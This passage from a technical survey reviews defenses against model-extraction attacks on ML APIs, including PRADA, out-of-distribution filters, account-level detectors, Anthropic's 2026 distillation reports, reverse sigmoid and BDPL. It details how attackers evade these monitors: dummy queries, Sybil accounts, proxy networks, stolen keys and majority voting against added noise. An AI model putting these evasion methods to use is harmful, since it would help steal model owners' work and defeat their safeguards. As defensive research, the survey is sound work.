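Random cover queries worked completely only on the smallest tree. The attacker has to keep the share low in almost every leaf, and random queries don't reach all the leaves often enough. Real data worked better as cover. An attacker who had a tenth of the training data and sent 40 cover queries per extraction query extracted between 29% and 76% of the leaves. One who had half of the training data extracted every tree in full, but could have trained a decent tree directly from that data.

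The evidence on false alarms is limited. The simulated honest clients sent data from the same source as the training data, and for Iris they sent only about 75 queries. Real clients may behave differently. For example, a loan applicant might raise the income figure step by step to see how much more they need for approval, and so search for the decision boundary just as an attacker does.

Quiring and colleagues expected the method to work for other models whose boundaries an attacker tries to locate, such as support vector machines, but it is hard to apply to a deep network. In a decision tree, each boundary is a threshold on one feature, so the owner can easily check whether a query is close to it. The boundaries of a deep image classifier curve through a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and there is no simple formula for the distance to the nearest one.

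### PRADA: comparing each query with earlier ones

Juuti and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring distances between queries. Their detector, PRADA (Protecting Against DNN Model Stealing Attacks), needs no information about the model's boundaries or training data. It processes each client's queries as follows:

1. Get the model's predicted class for the new image. If the client has sent no earlier image with that predicted class, store this one and wait for the next query.
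2. Otherwise, measure the distance from the new image to every stored image of the same predicted class. Add the smallest of these distances to a list, which all classes share.
3. Store the new image as well if its smallest distance is above a threshold for that class. The threshold starts at zero. Each time an image is stored, it rises to the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the stored images, unless it is already higher.
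4. Once the list has more than 100 entries, leave out those more than three standard deviations from the mean, and test how closely the rest follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
5. Raise an alarm if the test result is below a limit, δ, that the owner has chosen. Repeat the test after every further query.

The distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of the squared differences between pixels. The researchers called the stored images the growing set. Step 3 keeps this set small by leaving out images very similar to ones already in it.

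For step 4, Juuti's group used the Shapiro-Wilk test, which computes W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)². Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance on the list, x̄ is the mean, and the constants aᵢ reflect how the sorted values of a normal sample would be spaced. W lies between 0 and 1, and values near 1 mean the distances fit a normal distribution well. The group chose this test over two other normality tests they tried because it gave the largest difference between honest clients and attackers.

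The expectation that distances between an honest client's queries look normal comes from geometry. Distances between random pairs of points in a many-dimensional cube nearly follow a normal distribution, because the squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, and sums of many independent terms tend toward a bell curve. The argument applies only loosely to PRADA, since the pixels of a real picture aren't independent and PRADA records the distance to the nearest earlier image instead of a random one. The main evidence for the expectation is that the distances were close to normal when the researchers plotted them for both 200 ordinary digits and 600 ordinary traffic signs.

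Synthetic queries produce a different pattern because the attacker controls the distance between them. The seed attack by Papernot's group changes each pixel by a fixed step. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the step is 0.1, a 28-by-28-pixel image of a digit moves by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, whichever digit it shows, or slightly less if some pixels are already fully black or white. Hundreds of queries then have almost the same distance to their nearest neighbor, so the plot shows a tall spike instead of a bell curve.

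### How quickly PRADA detected attacks

Juuti's group tested PRADA with the older attacks by Tramèr's and Papernot's groups and with their own random-class and color-shifting variants of the seed attack. To simulate honest clients, they drew 6,000 images at random from ordinary collections of digits or traffic signs, including collections the victim had not been trained on, or generated images of pure noise. The table gives the number of queries each attacker had sent when PRADA detected the attack.

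| Victim and limit δ | False alarms | Tramèr | Papernot | Random classes | Color shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.95 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 140 | – |
| Digits, 0.96 | 0.0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | – |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0.0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Traffic signs, 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1%, without image sequences | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

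The seed attacks begin with ten real images per class, which makes 100 digits or 430 traffic signs, so PRADA usually raised an alarm almost as soon as the attacker switched to synthetic images. The benefit of this alarm depends on how much the attacker has already learned from the seeds. On traffic signs, the best copy trained on seeds alone agreed with the victim on only 32.0% of test images. On digits, the 100 seeds gave 82.9% agreement, and the full attack with 102,400 queries raised this to 97.9%. An alarm after 130 queries therefore comes too late to prevent a fairly good copy of the digit classifier.

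Tramèr's attack went undetected for longer because it began with 5,000 random images, and the distances between random images look normally distributed. PRADA detected it only when it began searching for decision boundaries. Juuti and colleagues were not worried by the delay, since this attack works poorly against deep networks. The delay would matter for simpler models. Equation solving against logistic regression took 41 random queries on average, so it would usually finish before PRADA ran its first test.

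The false-alarm percentages are the share of 50-query blocks with at least one alarm, with each honest client's 6,000 queries divided into 120 blocks. At a rate of 0.6%, about half of all honest clients would set off at least one alarm within 6,000 queries if the alarms fell at random. The alarms would probably cluster among clients with unusual images, which would lower that share, but an owner who bans clients at the first alarm should still want a rate much closer to zero.

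### Traffic signs seen from a moving car

For traffic signs, PRADA raised no false alarms at a limit of 0.87, but it missed the attack that pushes images toward random classes. This attack changed each pixel by 64 on a scale of 255, and the resulting distances happened to resemble those between real traffic signs. When the limit was raised to 0.94, PRADA detected the attack after 440 queries.

The stricter limit wrongly flags what may be the most obvious customer of a traffic sign classifier, a car that photographs a sign repeatedly as it approaches. Each picture differs only slightly from the last. Juuti's group simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures, each showing one sign from a decreasing distance. The first picture of a new sign is usually far from all earlier ones, while the next 29 are close to their predecessors. The distances are therefore a mix of many small values and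 a few large ones, much like those of an attacker who makes small changes to a seed image. At a limit of 0.94, the sequences set off many false alarms. The 0.1% rate in the table excludes these sequences.

An owner whose model serves cars would therefore have to use the lower limit and accept that PRADA misses one of the strongest attacks. That attack was also the best at fooling the victim model. When attackers used the copy from this attack to craft adversarial examples meant to produce a particular wrong answer, 84.8% worked on the victim, compared with 41.1% for the attack by Papernot's group.

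The paper's abstract states that PRADA detects all earlier extraction attacks without false positives. With suitable limits, this is correct for the attacks by Tramèr's and Papernot's groups, but it doesn't cover the researchers' own attack on traffic signs. In their June 2019 conference slides, Juuti and colleagues more cautiously described robust detection as "still an open problem".

They recommended choosing the limit during a trial period in which only honest clients use the API, and setting it as high as possible without causing false alarms. This assumes that later clients will behave like the first ones. If a service starts with clients who upload unrelated photographs and then signs up a car manufacturer, the owner will have to choose the limit again.

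### Storage and other kinds of data

PRADA has to store some of each client's queries. After 6,000 queries, the growing set of an honest client contained between 1,804 and 3,374 images. This took 1 to 2 MB for digits and about 30 MB for traffic signs, so a few hundred clients would need a few gigabytes, which a cloud service could easily store. But these images were tiny. The traffic signs were only 32 by 32 pixels. A classifier for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels would need about 49 times as much storage, or roughly 1.5 GB per client, unless the owner compressed the images. PRADA also has to compare each new query with all the stored images of its class, so it becomes slower as the set grows. *ES Attack* (2020), which presents a later extraction method, judged PRADA's response time too long for a commercial service.

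In principle, PRADA works with any input for which the model's owner can define a distance. For sound, for example, Juuti's group suggested differences in decibels. Distance is harder to define for text, because two questions can share most of their words and mean different things. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) found that the assumptions behind PRADA and similar detectors do not directly apply to text queries sent to language models.

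### Evading PRADA from a single account

Juuti and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows exactly how PRADA works, including the value of δ. Such an attacker could change the step size so that the distances between synthetic images look natural. They thought this might make the copy worse, since the best step for evading detection isn't necessarily the best for learning about the model. Their own traffic sign attack suggests that attackers won't always face this trade-off. They had chosen its large step because it produced more effective adversarial examples, and as a side effect the attack escaped detection at the lower limits.

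The attacker can also add dummy queries, which contribute nothing to the copy but fill the gaps in the distribution until it looks like a bell curve. The researchers calculated how many would be necessary:

| Victim | Attack | Useful queries | Dummy queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Papernot | 1,600 | 14,274 |
| Digits | Random classes | 1,600 | 4,764 |
| Digits | Tramèr | 10,000 | 79,980 |
| Traffic signs | Papernot | 6,680 | 41,160 |
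| Traffic signs | Random classes (δ = 0.94) | 6,680 | 19,986 |
| Traffic signs | Color shifts | 6,680 | 39,972 |
| Traffic signs | Tramèr | 10,000 | 99,990 |

The attacker needs 3 to 10 dummy queries for each useful one, which multiplies a cost that was low to begin with. At the 2018 price of $1 to $2 per thousand queries, the cheapest of these attacks would have cost $6 to $13 including dummy queries, and the most expensive $110 to $220.

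An attacker might need more dummy queries than calculated, because the researchers only inserted suitable distances into PRADA's list and failed when they tried to make images that would produce them. Random noise, or real images with noise added, produced a second peak in the distribution far from the first. They also tried generating candidates and sending only those that kept W above the limit, but after about 50 queries they had to generate thousands of candidates to find one that qualified. The calculation therefore gives a lower bound, and it remained unclear whether an attacker could get close to it. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) cites dummy queries as a weakness of PRADA, but relies on this same analysis. It adds that attackers could disguise their images so that the pixel distances no longer show how closely related they are.

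*FDINet* (2023), a paper on a later detector, repeated the test with real images as dummy queries. Evading that detector took 2.5 to 5.8 extra queries for each useful one, a similar burden.

Some later attacks evade PRADA without dummy queries. *ES Attack* needs no seeds. It starts from random noise and gradually turns it into images the copy can learn from. When the researchers checked 300,000 of the attack's queries to a digit classifier, PRADA raised no alarm. However, copying a model of this kind takes about 120 million queries, at a cost of about $30,000, so an owner could notice the attack by counting queries.

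PRADA has two further weaknesses. *D-ADD* found it insensitive to attackers who send ordinary photographs, as in Knockoff Nets. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that it still catches a lone attacker but not one who spreads the queries over many accounts.

### After an alarm

The simplest response is to block the client. This works best when the model has only one client, for example when it runs inside a phone or a car and protected hardware hides its parameters, because the attacker then has nowhere else to send queries. On an online service, a blocked attacker can open another account.

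After an alarm, the owner can also keep answering queries but give wrong answers. Juuti and colleagues suggested returning the second or third most likely class. An attacker who has just altered an image might believe that the change pushed it across a boundary, and would then train the copy on a boundary that doesn't exist. Quiring and colleagues tried random answers on their decision trees. The leaf-by-leaf attack treated each random change as a new boundary and kept searching. When the researchers stopped it after a million queries, it had extracted no more of the tree than it had by the time of the alarm. An attack that trains a network on all the answers together would probably be disrupted less, since its training data would still include the correct answers from before the alarm.

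If the alarm is false, returning wrong answers is also riskier than suspending the account. A customer whose account stops working will complain, and the owner can check the log and restore access. A car that receives the second most likely traffic sign cannot detect the error. When a detector's error rates are uncertain, a milder response, such as having a person review the account, makes more sense. Kesarwani's group suggested another mild response, charging clients more per query as their extraction status rises. This slows an attacker without cutting off honest customers, although the most loyal customers end up paying the highest prices.

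## Detecting unfamiliar queries and attacks spread over many accounts

PRADA measures only the distances between a client's queries and ignores what the pictures show. The photographs in a Knockoff Nets attack are unrelated, so the distances between them vary much as an honest client's do. *D-ADD* tested PRADA on one account that sent pictures of clothing to a digit classifier and another that sent CIFAR100 photographs to a CIFAR10 classifier. The attackers' Shapiro-Wilk scores were only slightly lower than those of honest clients. The results were similar when images like the victim's own made up 10% to 30% of the attackers' queries.

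The subject of a query image is a better clue to an attack, because customers of a digit classifier have no reason to send it pictures of shirts. The next detectors therefore looked for out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the victim model's training data.

### Checking the network's internal activations

Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2018), in *When Not to Classify*, pointed out that the random queries used by Tramèr's group would fail such a check. Random pixels resemble none of the classes, so even ten of these queries would expose the sender, and dividing them among many bots wouldn't help the attacker. The researchers therefore chose an attack that was harder to detect, the seed attack by Papernot's group, which uses slightly altered digits.

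Their detector uses the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way from pixels to scores. The owner first runs the training images through the network and fits a probability distribution to the activations of each class. The detector then processes each query as follows:

1. Take the class that the network predicts, for example "7".
2. Find the other class whose distribution best fits the query's activations, for example "1".
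3. Compute how well the activations fit "7" and "1", and scale the two numbers to sum to one. Call this pair P.
4. Scale the network's confidence scores for the same two classes in the same way. Call this pair Q.
5. Compute the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ Pᵢ ln(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), which is zero when the pairs agree. Raise an alarm if it exceeds a threshold.

For an ordinary 7, P might be (0.95, 0.05) and Q (0.90, 0.10), which gives a divergence of 0.02. If the image is an altered 1 that the network classifies as a 7 with the same confidence, Q stays the same but P might be (0.20, 0.80), and the divergence rises to 1.36.

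The full version repeats this for several layers and keeps the largest result. It also gives more weight to pairs of classes that the network rarely confuses. Since extraction takes many queries, Wang and colleagues combined the results for whole batches. Averaging them gave an AUC of about 0.95, meaning that a random batch of attack queries scores higher than a random honest batch about 95% of the time. They got better results by dividing each batch into groups of five and raising an alarm if any group exceeded the threshold.

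The researchers tested only a digit classifier, and only from the attacker's fourth round of training. By then the copy was 69% accurate, and about 80% of the evasion attempts based on it succeeded. This result therefore gives little support to the paper's claim that the detector catches attackers before they can launch effective evasion attacks. The experiment also didn't include Knockoff Nets.

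### A filter for unrelated photographs

In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Buse Atli and colleagues designed a detector specifically for Knockoff Nets. They placed a second classifier in front of the API to sort inputs into "in" and "out". They trained it on the victim's training images as examples of "in" and 90,000 photographs from ImageNet as examples of "out". To build it, they took a network already trained on ImageNet and replaced only its final layer, using logistic regression. An owner can train such a filter in minutes on an ordinary processor.

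The test used the victim's own test images as honest queries and 10,000 other ImageNet photographs as attack queries. The last column of the table shows the best result among three general methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, with thresholds that accepted 95% of honest queries.

| Victim's task | Attack queries caught | Honest queries accepted | Attack queries caught, best general method |
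|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of eye disease | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Traffic signs | 99% | 99% | 94% |
| CIFAR10 | 96% | 96% | 91% |
| Bird species | 93% | 93% | 43% |
| Objects (Caltech256) | 63% | 56% | 13% |

The results stayed within three percentage points when the attack queries came from OpenImages, a collection not used to train the filter. The general methods were at a disadvantage because they are trained only on the victim's data, without examples of unrelated photographs.

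On the object classifier, the filter did little better than chance, refusing 44% of honest queries and letting 37% of attack queries through. Two of the general methods caught 87% and 88% of attack queries but also refused 44% of honest ones, which is still far too many. A model for 256 kinds of everyday objects has few unfamiliar inputs, because a photograph of a household object is a normal request whether a customer or an attacker sends it. For a service with 10,000 labels, almost any photograph would be normal. Atli's group concluded that the filter suits models with a specific task, such as reading traffic signs.

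Even for those models, the figures are probably optimistic, because the "honest" images came from the same collections as the training images, and such collections often have a recognizable look. CIFAR10 pictures, for example, are only 32 pixels wide and became blurry when the researchers enlarged them to 224. The filter identified them 96% of the time, although ImageNet also contains many animals and vehicles. It may have relied partly on the blur, in which case it could refuse a customer's sharp photograph of a cat.

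### Attackers with the right kind of data

An attacker who knows that an API identifies birds can collect photographs of birds, which makes the attack harder to detect and tends to produce a better copy. When Atli's group sent retina photographs to the other four victim models, the copies' accuracy was only between 3.9% and 41.9%. If the attacker's images are just like the victim's training data, a filter can't distinguish them better than chance. The researchers considered this limit inherent to every method that looks for out-of-distribution queries, and concluded that a strong but realistic attacker could copy a complex model without being detected.

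How much this matters depends on what such an attacker can still gain from the API. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) found that an attacker with even a small amount of data like the victim's gets little from the API besides labels, and that the attacker's costs are comparable to the victim's. If so, the filter is effective if it forces attackers to collect relevant data. But labeling images for eye disease normally takes a specialist's time, so someone with unlabeled retina photographs could still save a great deal by getting the labels from an API. The filter offers the most protection when relevant images are scarce, and very little when attackers can find them with a search engine.

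### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an API has 10,000 clients, one of whom is copying the model, and a detector catches every attacker but wrongly flags 1% of honest clients. It will raise one true alarm and about 100 false ones, so only about 1% of its alarms will be correct. An owner who bans every flagged client will ban about 100 honest customers along with the attacker. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.01% for half of the alarms to be correct.

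The problem is worse if the owner acts on single queries. The bird filter wrongly refuses 7% of images from honest customers. If these errors were independent, an honest customer who sent 100 images would have a 99.9% chance of at least one refusal.

Judging a client by many queries at once greatly reduces errors. If the owner raises an alarm only when the filter rejects more than half of a client's 20 latest pictures, the chance of flagging an honest client falls to about two in 100 million. The filter rejects 93% of an attacker's pictures, so an attacker would almost certainly still be caught. But these figures again assume that errors are independent, and real errors cluster. For example, the filter might reject nearly all the pictures from a museum that sends drawings of birds instead of photographs.

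### Detectors that judge the whole account

Later detectors combined both ideas, comparing each client's recent queries as a group with data typical for the model. *HODA* (2021) sorts a client's queries by how hard they are for the model and compares the resulting histogram with the one for normal queries. One version detected all the simulated attackers after 100 queries each.

*D-ADD* compares activations instead. For each class, the owner stores the mean and covariance of the training images' activations, which describe where the class lies and how its features vary together. The detector keeps a sliding window of each account's latest queries, groups them by predicted class, computes the same statistics and measures how far they are from the stored ones. The account's score is a weighted sum of these differences over the classes.

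Testing queries as a group helps because random variation averages out. Suppose an attacker's images differ from the training images by an average of one standard deviation on some feature. A single such image is unremarkable, since many honest images differ by as much. But the mean of 25 honest images varies only a fifth as much as a single image, so the same difference in the mean of 25 queries amounts to five standard deviations.

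Mei's group assumes that honest queries are, on the whole, closer to the training data than an attacker's. This is weaker than assuming that every attack query is unfamiliar, and it allows for honest clients who send some unfamiliar images. The researchers also added a correction for customers like the museum, whose honest queries as a whole differ from the training data. The detector needs neither training nor examples of attacks. They report that it substantially outperformed earlier detectors, including when honest queries differed from the training data in style or in the mix of classes. It still can't identify an attacker whose images resemble those of honest clients.

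### Spreading the attack over many accounts

All these account-based methods are vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one attacker divides the queries among many accounts. *HODA* calculates that an attacker who wants 50,000 answers but can send only 100 queries per account needs 500 accounts, each with its own email address or phone number. The paper argues that this greatly raises the cost of an attack. At 2018 prices, the queries would have cost $50 to $100, so the accounts could easily have cost more.

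A filter that judges each query separately works the same way whichever account the query comes from, so spreading an attack over many accounts doesn't help evade it. Atli's group listed this as an advantage of their detector. *FlowGuard* (2026), a defense for systems that detect intrusions in energy networks, uses the same approach and compares an attack from a single client with one spread over 100 identities. However, such a filter can't average out its errors over a client's queries. Judging whole accounts reduces false alarms but gives attackers a reason to open more accounts.

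Researchers have proposed several ways to make Sybil attacks harder:

- **Identity checks.** *DAWN* (2019), which is mainly about watermarks, recommends requiring a verified phone number or credit card at sign-up.
- **Linking accounts.** *DAWN* also suggests looking for accounts with similar query patterns or IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections.
- **Pooling statistics.** The owner can analyze several clients' queries together, as the monitor by Kesarwani's group did for decision trees. The difficulty is choosing the group, because adding honest clients hides the attack.
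- **Large minimum purchases.** Atli's group considered charging every client in advance for more than 100,000 queries. At 2018 prices that would be at least $100 to $200 per account, or $50,000 to $100,000 for 500 accounts, but it would also drive away small customers.
- **Answers that are hard to combine.** *ADAGE* (2025) protects models that return lists of numbers describing an input. Each account receives these numbers in a differently transformed form, so an attacker has to send some of the same queries from two accounts to learn how to convert one form into the other. This can't protect a classifier's labels, which have to be the same for everyone.

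Atli's group doubted that any detector would catch a widely distributed attack and thought that identity checks and query rate limits would only slow it down.

### What AI companies reported in 2026

The early papers treated Sybil attacks as a theoretical possibility, but in 2026 companies that sell access to language models described them as routine. These companies call the copying "distillation", the general term for training one model on another's outputs, which is legitimate when the original model's owner permits it.

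In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of extracting capabilities from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. These accounts generated over 16 million exchanges, or roughly 670 each. Much of the access came through proxy services, which resell Claude to customers in places where Anthropic doesn't offer it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time and mixed extraction queries with unrelated customers' requests. Juuti's group had considered a similar way to evade PRADA, in which the attacker adds dummy queries.

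In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese companies. For four of them, it gives enough detail to estimate the traffic per account:

| Company | Period | Requests | Accounts | Requests per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 270 |
| Alibaba | busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 850 |
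| Zhipu | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |

A detector that needs 100 queries could not have classified the typical Moonshot account, which made only 56 requests. Checking for unfamiliar content might not have worked either, because the queries came from ordinary use. According to Anthropic, Moonshot's own customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, but the company forwarded their questions to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training.

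Anthropic mostly describes signals about the accounts and how they relate to each other. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic also used IP addresses and request metadata, and looked for variations of the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), recommends watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for usage out of proportion to the subscription. Because the copying companies also spread their traffic over several providers and cloud platforms, the agencies want those providers and platforms to compare their data.

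Attackers can evade most of these signals. Anthropic reports that they use stolen credit cards, disposable email addresses, connections routed through home internet lines and access keys stolen from real customers, all of which weaken the sign-up checks that *DAWN* proposed. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another pool. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to the organization behind them so it can ban them together, and it asks suspicious users to verify their identity.

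Most of these details come from a company with a commercial interest. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. But the US agencies reached similar conclusions, and OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Together, these reports are strong evidence that attacks through many accounts happen. They reveal much less about how well the signals work, since a provider can count only the campaigns it has found.

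In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) attributes the drop to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning, so at least part of the gain came from giving clients less to copy. The classifiers have a false-positive rate below 0.1%, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), but customers may have to pay for blocked legitimate requests. If that rate applies to individual requests, up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests could go unanswered. The US agencies also recommend a less visible response, which is to keep answering suspected attackers but subtly alter the answers.

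## Adding noise to confidence scores and to answers near the decision boundary

An API can also alter the answers it gives to every client. The owner then needs no detector, and an attacker gains nothing by spreading queries over many accounts, because the noise doesn't depend on who is asking. The early methods distorted the confidence scores while trying to keep the top label, or sometimes changed the label itself. Unlike a later method, they did not calculate how each altered answer would affect a copy's training.

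### Reverse sigmoid

Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, proposed a formula known as reverse sigmoid. If the model gives class j the score yⱼ, the API returns

ŷⱼ = α · [yⱼ − β · (s(γ · ln(yⱼ/(1 − yⱼ))) − ½)]

The sigmoid function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), turns log-odds into a probability. The owner chooses β, which controls the size of the distortion, and γ, which controls its shape. The factor α makes the returned scores sum to one. The formula subtracts from scores above 0.5 and adds to scores below 0.5. It is not random, so an attacker learns nothing new by repeating a query.

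The table applies the formula to a prediction with three classes, using β = 1 and γ = 0.2.

| Step | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Log-odds | 2.20 | −2.44 | −3.89 |
| Sigmoid of 0.2 × log-odds | 0.608 | 0.380 | 0.315 |
| Amount subtracted | 0.108 | −0.120 | −0.185 |
| Result before rescaling | 0.792 | 0.200 | 0.205 |
| Returned score | 0.662 | 0.167 | 0.172 |

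Class A still has the highest score. Class B was four times as likely as class C, but C now scores slightly higher. An attacker who knows β and γ can't simply reverse the calculation, because different original scores can give the same result. For example, 0.02 and 0.094 both become 0.205 before rescaling. With two possible original scores for each class, there are up to 2ᴷ combinations for K classes, or 1,024 for ten classes.

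High scores become ambiguous too. If the original scores are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the API returns 0.639, 0.181 and 0.181. The returned top score is lower than in the first example, although the original was higher. A client who sends every prediction below 0.90 to a human reviewer would have to send both predictions.

Lee's group tested the formula on five image data sets and one set of film reviews. They set aside a third of the training data, and the attacker drew real examples from it to send to the API. The next table shows how often the copies agreed with the original model after 19,200 queries, when the attacker trained them on the returned scores as if they were genuine.

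| Data set | Agreement, no defense | Agreement, reverse sigmoid | Noise per query, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93% | 68% | 3.27 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 95% | 70% | 1.72 |
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 82% | 40% | 1.26 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 48% | 2% | 2.30 |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 62% | 37% | 2.20 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 84% | 60% | 0.48 |

A nat is the unit of Kullback-Leibler divergence computed with the natural logarithm. The three-class example above has a divergence of 0.29 nats, so the noise on MNIST was more than ten times as large.

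The defended API was as accurate as the original model on every data set except CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell from 75% to 73%. But the formula sometimes changes the top label, and on CIFAR-10 the API's label matched the original model's on only 85% of inputs.

Lee and colleagues report that their defense lowers the copy's accuracy by at least 20% or forces the attacker to make up to 64 times as many queries. The 20% was partly a target, because they searched for values of β and γ that would achieve it. The factor of 64 comes from comparing attacks on an undefended digit classifier. An attacker with scores reached 97% agreement using 300 real images, while one with only labels reached 96% using 19,200. On CIFAR-10 the factor was four, because 78% agreement took 4,800 queries with scores and 19,200 with only labels. Lee's group estimated that image classification services charge about $1 to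 $10 per thousand queries. At those prices, the CIFAR-10 attack would cost $5 to $48 with scores and $19 to $192 with only labels.

### Ignoring the scores

An attacker who suspects that the scores are false can train on the top label alone. Lee's group tried this on CIFAR-10, along with three attacks that used their knowledge of the defense to make sense of the scores:

| Attack on the defended CIFAR-10 model | Agreement |
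|---|---|
| Put the same formula at the end of the copy | 10% |
| Train with squared error instead of cross-entropy | 18% |
| Train a small network to recover the original scores | 22% |
| Keep only the top label | 78% |

When the attacker ignored the scores, the copy returned almost to the 82% it reached without any defense. Orekondy and colleagues confirmed this with Knockoff Nets on CIFAR-10. An attacker who trained only on labels regained up to 100% of the original performance against both reverse sigmoid and a version of their own defense that preserved the top label.

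Lee's group expected this. They aimed to force attackers to rely on labels alone, because no defense that keeps the labels correct can do better. Reverse sigmoid therefore protects a model about as well as withholding the scores does. This protection is more useful for a model that classifies 200 bird species than for one with ten classes.

Tests suggest that reverse sigmoid gives clients poor information about confidence, although the argument for using it is that it preserves some of that information. On MNIST, the average error was 0.17 per class, which adds up over ten classes to a distance of 1.7 between the original and returned scores, out of a possible 2. A label treated as a score of 1 would be much closer to the original scores, because the digit classifier is nearly always confident. Orekondy's group found that even at a distance of 1.0, the digit scores had an average entropy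 of 3.02 bits, compared with 3.32 for ten equal scores, so a client would learn little from them beyond which class scored highest.

### Changing labels near the boundary

If correct labels are enough to train a copy, the owner has to make some of them wrong. Zheng, Ye and colleagues looked for a way to do this without spoiling most honest queries. Many attacks, including line search and the seed attack by Papernot's group, send queries close to the decision boundary, while most honest queries are probably far from it. In Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, the boundary differentially private layer adds noise only near that boundary. It works with models that have two classes and return only a label, and it processes each query as follows:

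1. If a client has sent exactly the same query before, return the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, compute the true label and check whether the query is within a distance Δ of the decision boundary.
3. If it isn't, return the true label.
4. If it is, flip the label with a fixed probability, store the result and return it.

Quiring's group had drawn a similar margin around the boundaries of decision trees, but used it to detect attacks. A neural network has no formula for the distance to its boundary, so BDPL raises and lowers each query's features by Δ, one at a time, and runs the model on each altered query. If any label differs from the original, the boundary lies within Δ of the query. This check finds every query within Δ of the boundary if the boundary is nearly flat at that scale and distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each feature.

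To check whether a query is near the decision boundary, BDPL makes two extra predictions per feature. For a mushroom classifier with 113 features, that is 226 extra predictions per query. A color photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features and would require more than 300,000, so BDPL in this form is impractical for large image classifiers.

For step 4, the researchers adapted randomized response, a survey technique for sensitive questions. Respondents randomly change some of their answers, so nobody can be sure that any particular answer is true. BDPL keeps the true label with probability

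p = ½ + √(e^(2ε) − 1) / (2 + 2e^ε)

and flips it otherwise. The owner chooses ε, and smaller values mean more noise. At ε = 0.64, the API flips 22.2% of the labels in the zone. At ε = 0.01 it flips 46.5%, which is close to a coin toss.

### What the guarantee covers

The formula for p comes from a guarantee that Zheng's group calls ε-boundary differential privacy. Given the labels returned for any two queries in the zone, let S be the probability that their true labels are the same and D the probability that they differ. The guarantee is that S/D lies between e^−ε and e^ε. At ε = 0.01, that range is 0.99 to 1.01, so an attacker learns almost nothing from the two answers about whether the boundary runs between the queries.

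Zheng and colleagues conclude that no number of queries lets an attacker locate the boundary more precisely than the zone allows, but their proof doesn't establish this. The proof covers two answers at a time and assumes that, before seeing them, the attacker thinks the true labels are equally likely to match or differ. But an attacker who sends two almost identical inputs already knows that their true labels are probably the same.

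An attacker can also overcome the noise by taking the majority answer across many similar inputs. At ε = 0.01, the API gives the correct answer 53.5% of the time. If an attacker sends 800 slightly different inputs from the same side of the boundary, the majority answer has about a 98% chance of being correct. The 800 predictions would have cost eight cents at Amazon's price of $0.0001 each.

The edges of the zone are another weakness. Suppose a bank refuses loans to applicants who earn less than 40 thousand dollars, and BDPL adds noise between 38 and 42 thousand. An attacker who tries many incomes will find that the answers are consistent below 38 and above 42 but mixed in between, and can infer that the threshold is in the middle. This is harder with a curved boundary and many features, but the attacker can still use the noise to tell roughly where the boundary is.

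Theory also suggests that this kind of noise reduces accuracy as much for honest clients as for attackers. Xian, Hong and Ding (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense*, analyzed an idealized version in which a fair coin toss decides every label in the zone. If 20% of all queries fall in the zone, honest clients get 10% wrong answers. An attacker who looks for the model that best fits the answers can't distinguish the true model from one that is wrong throughout the zone. If the attacker picks one of the two at random, it will agree with the true model on an expected 90% of queries, the same as the share of correct answers that honest clients receive. The result applies only to attackers who train in this way and use no other information, so an attacker who looks for the edges of the zone might do better.

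### Why repeated queries must get the same answer

Without the stored answers in step 1, an attacker could send the same query hundreds of times and take the majority label. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general attack on noisy APIs. The attacker first sends each query twice and estimates the uncertainty of the average answer. If it is too large, the attacker doubles the number of repeats and tries again. Once the averages are precise enough, the attacker can solve for the parameters of a linear model as if there were no noise.

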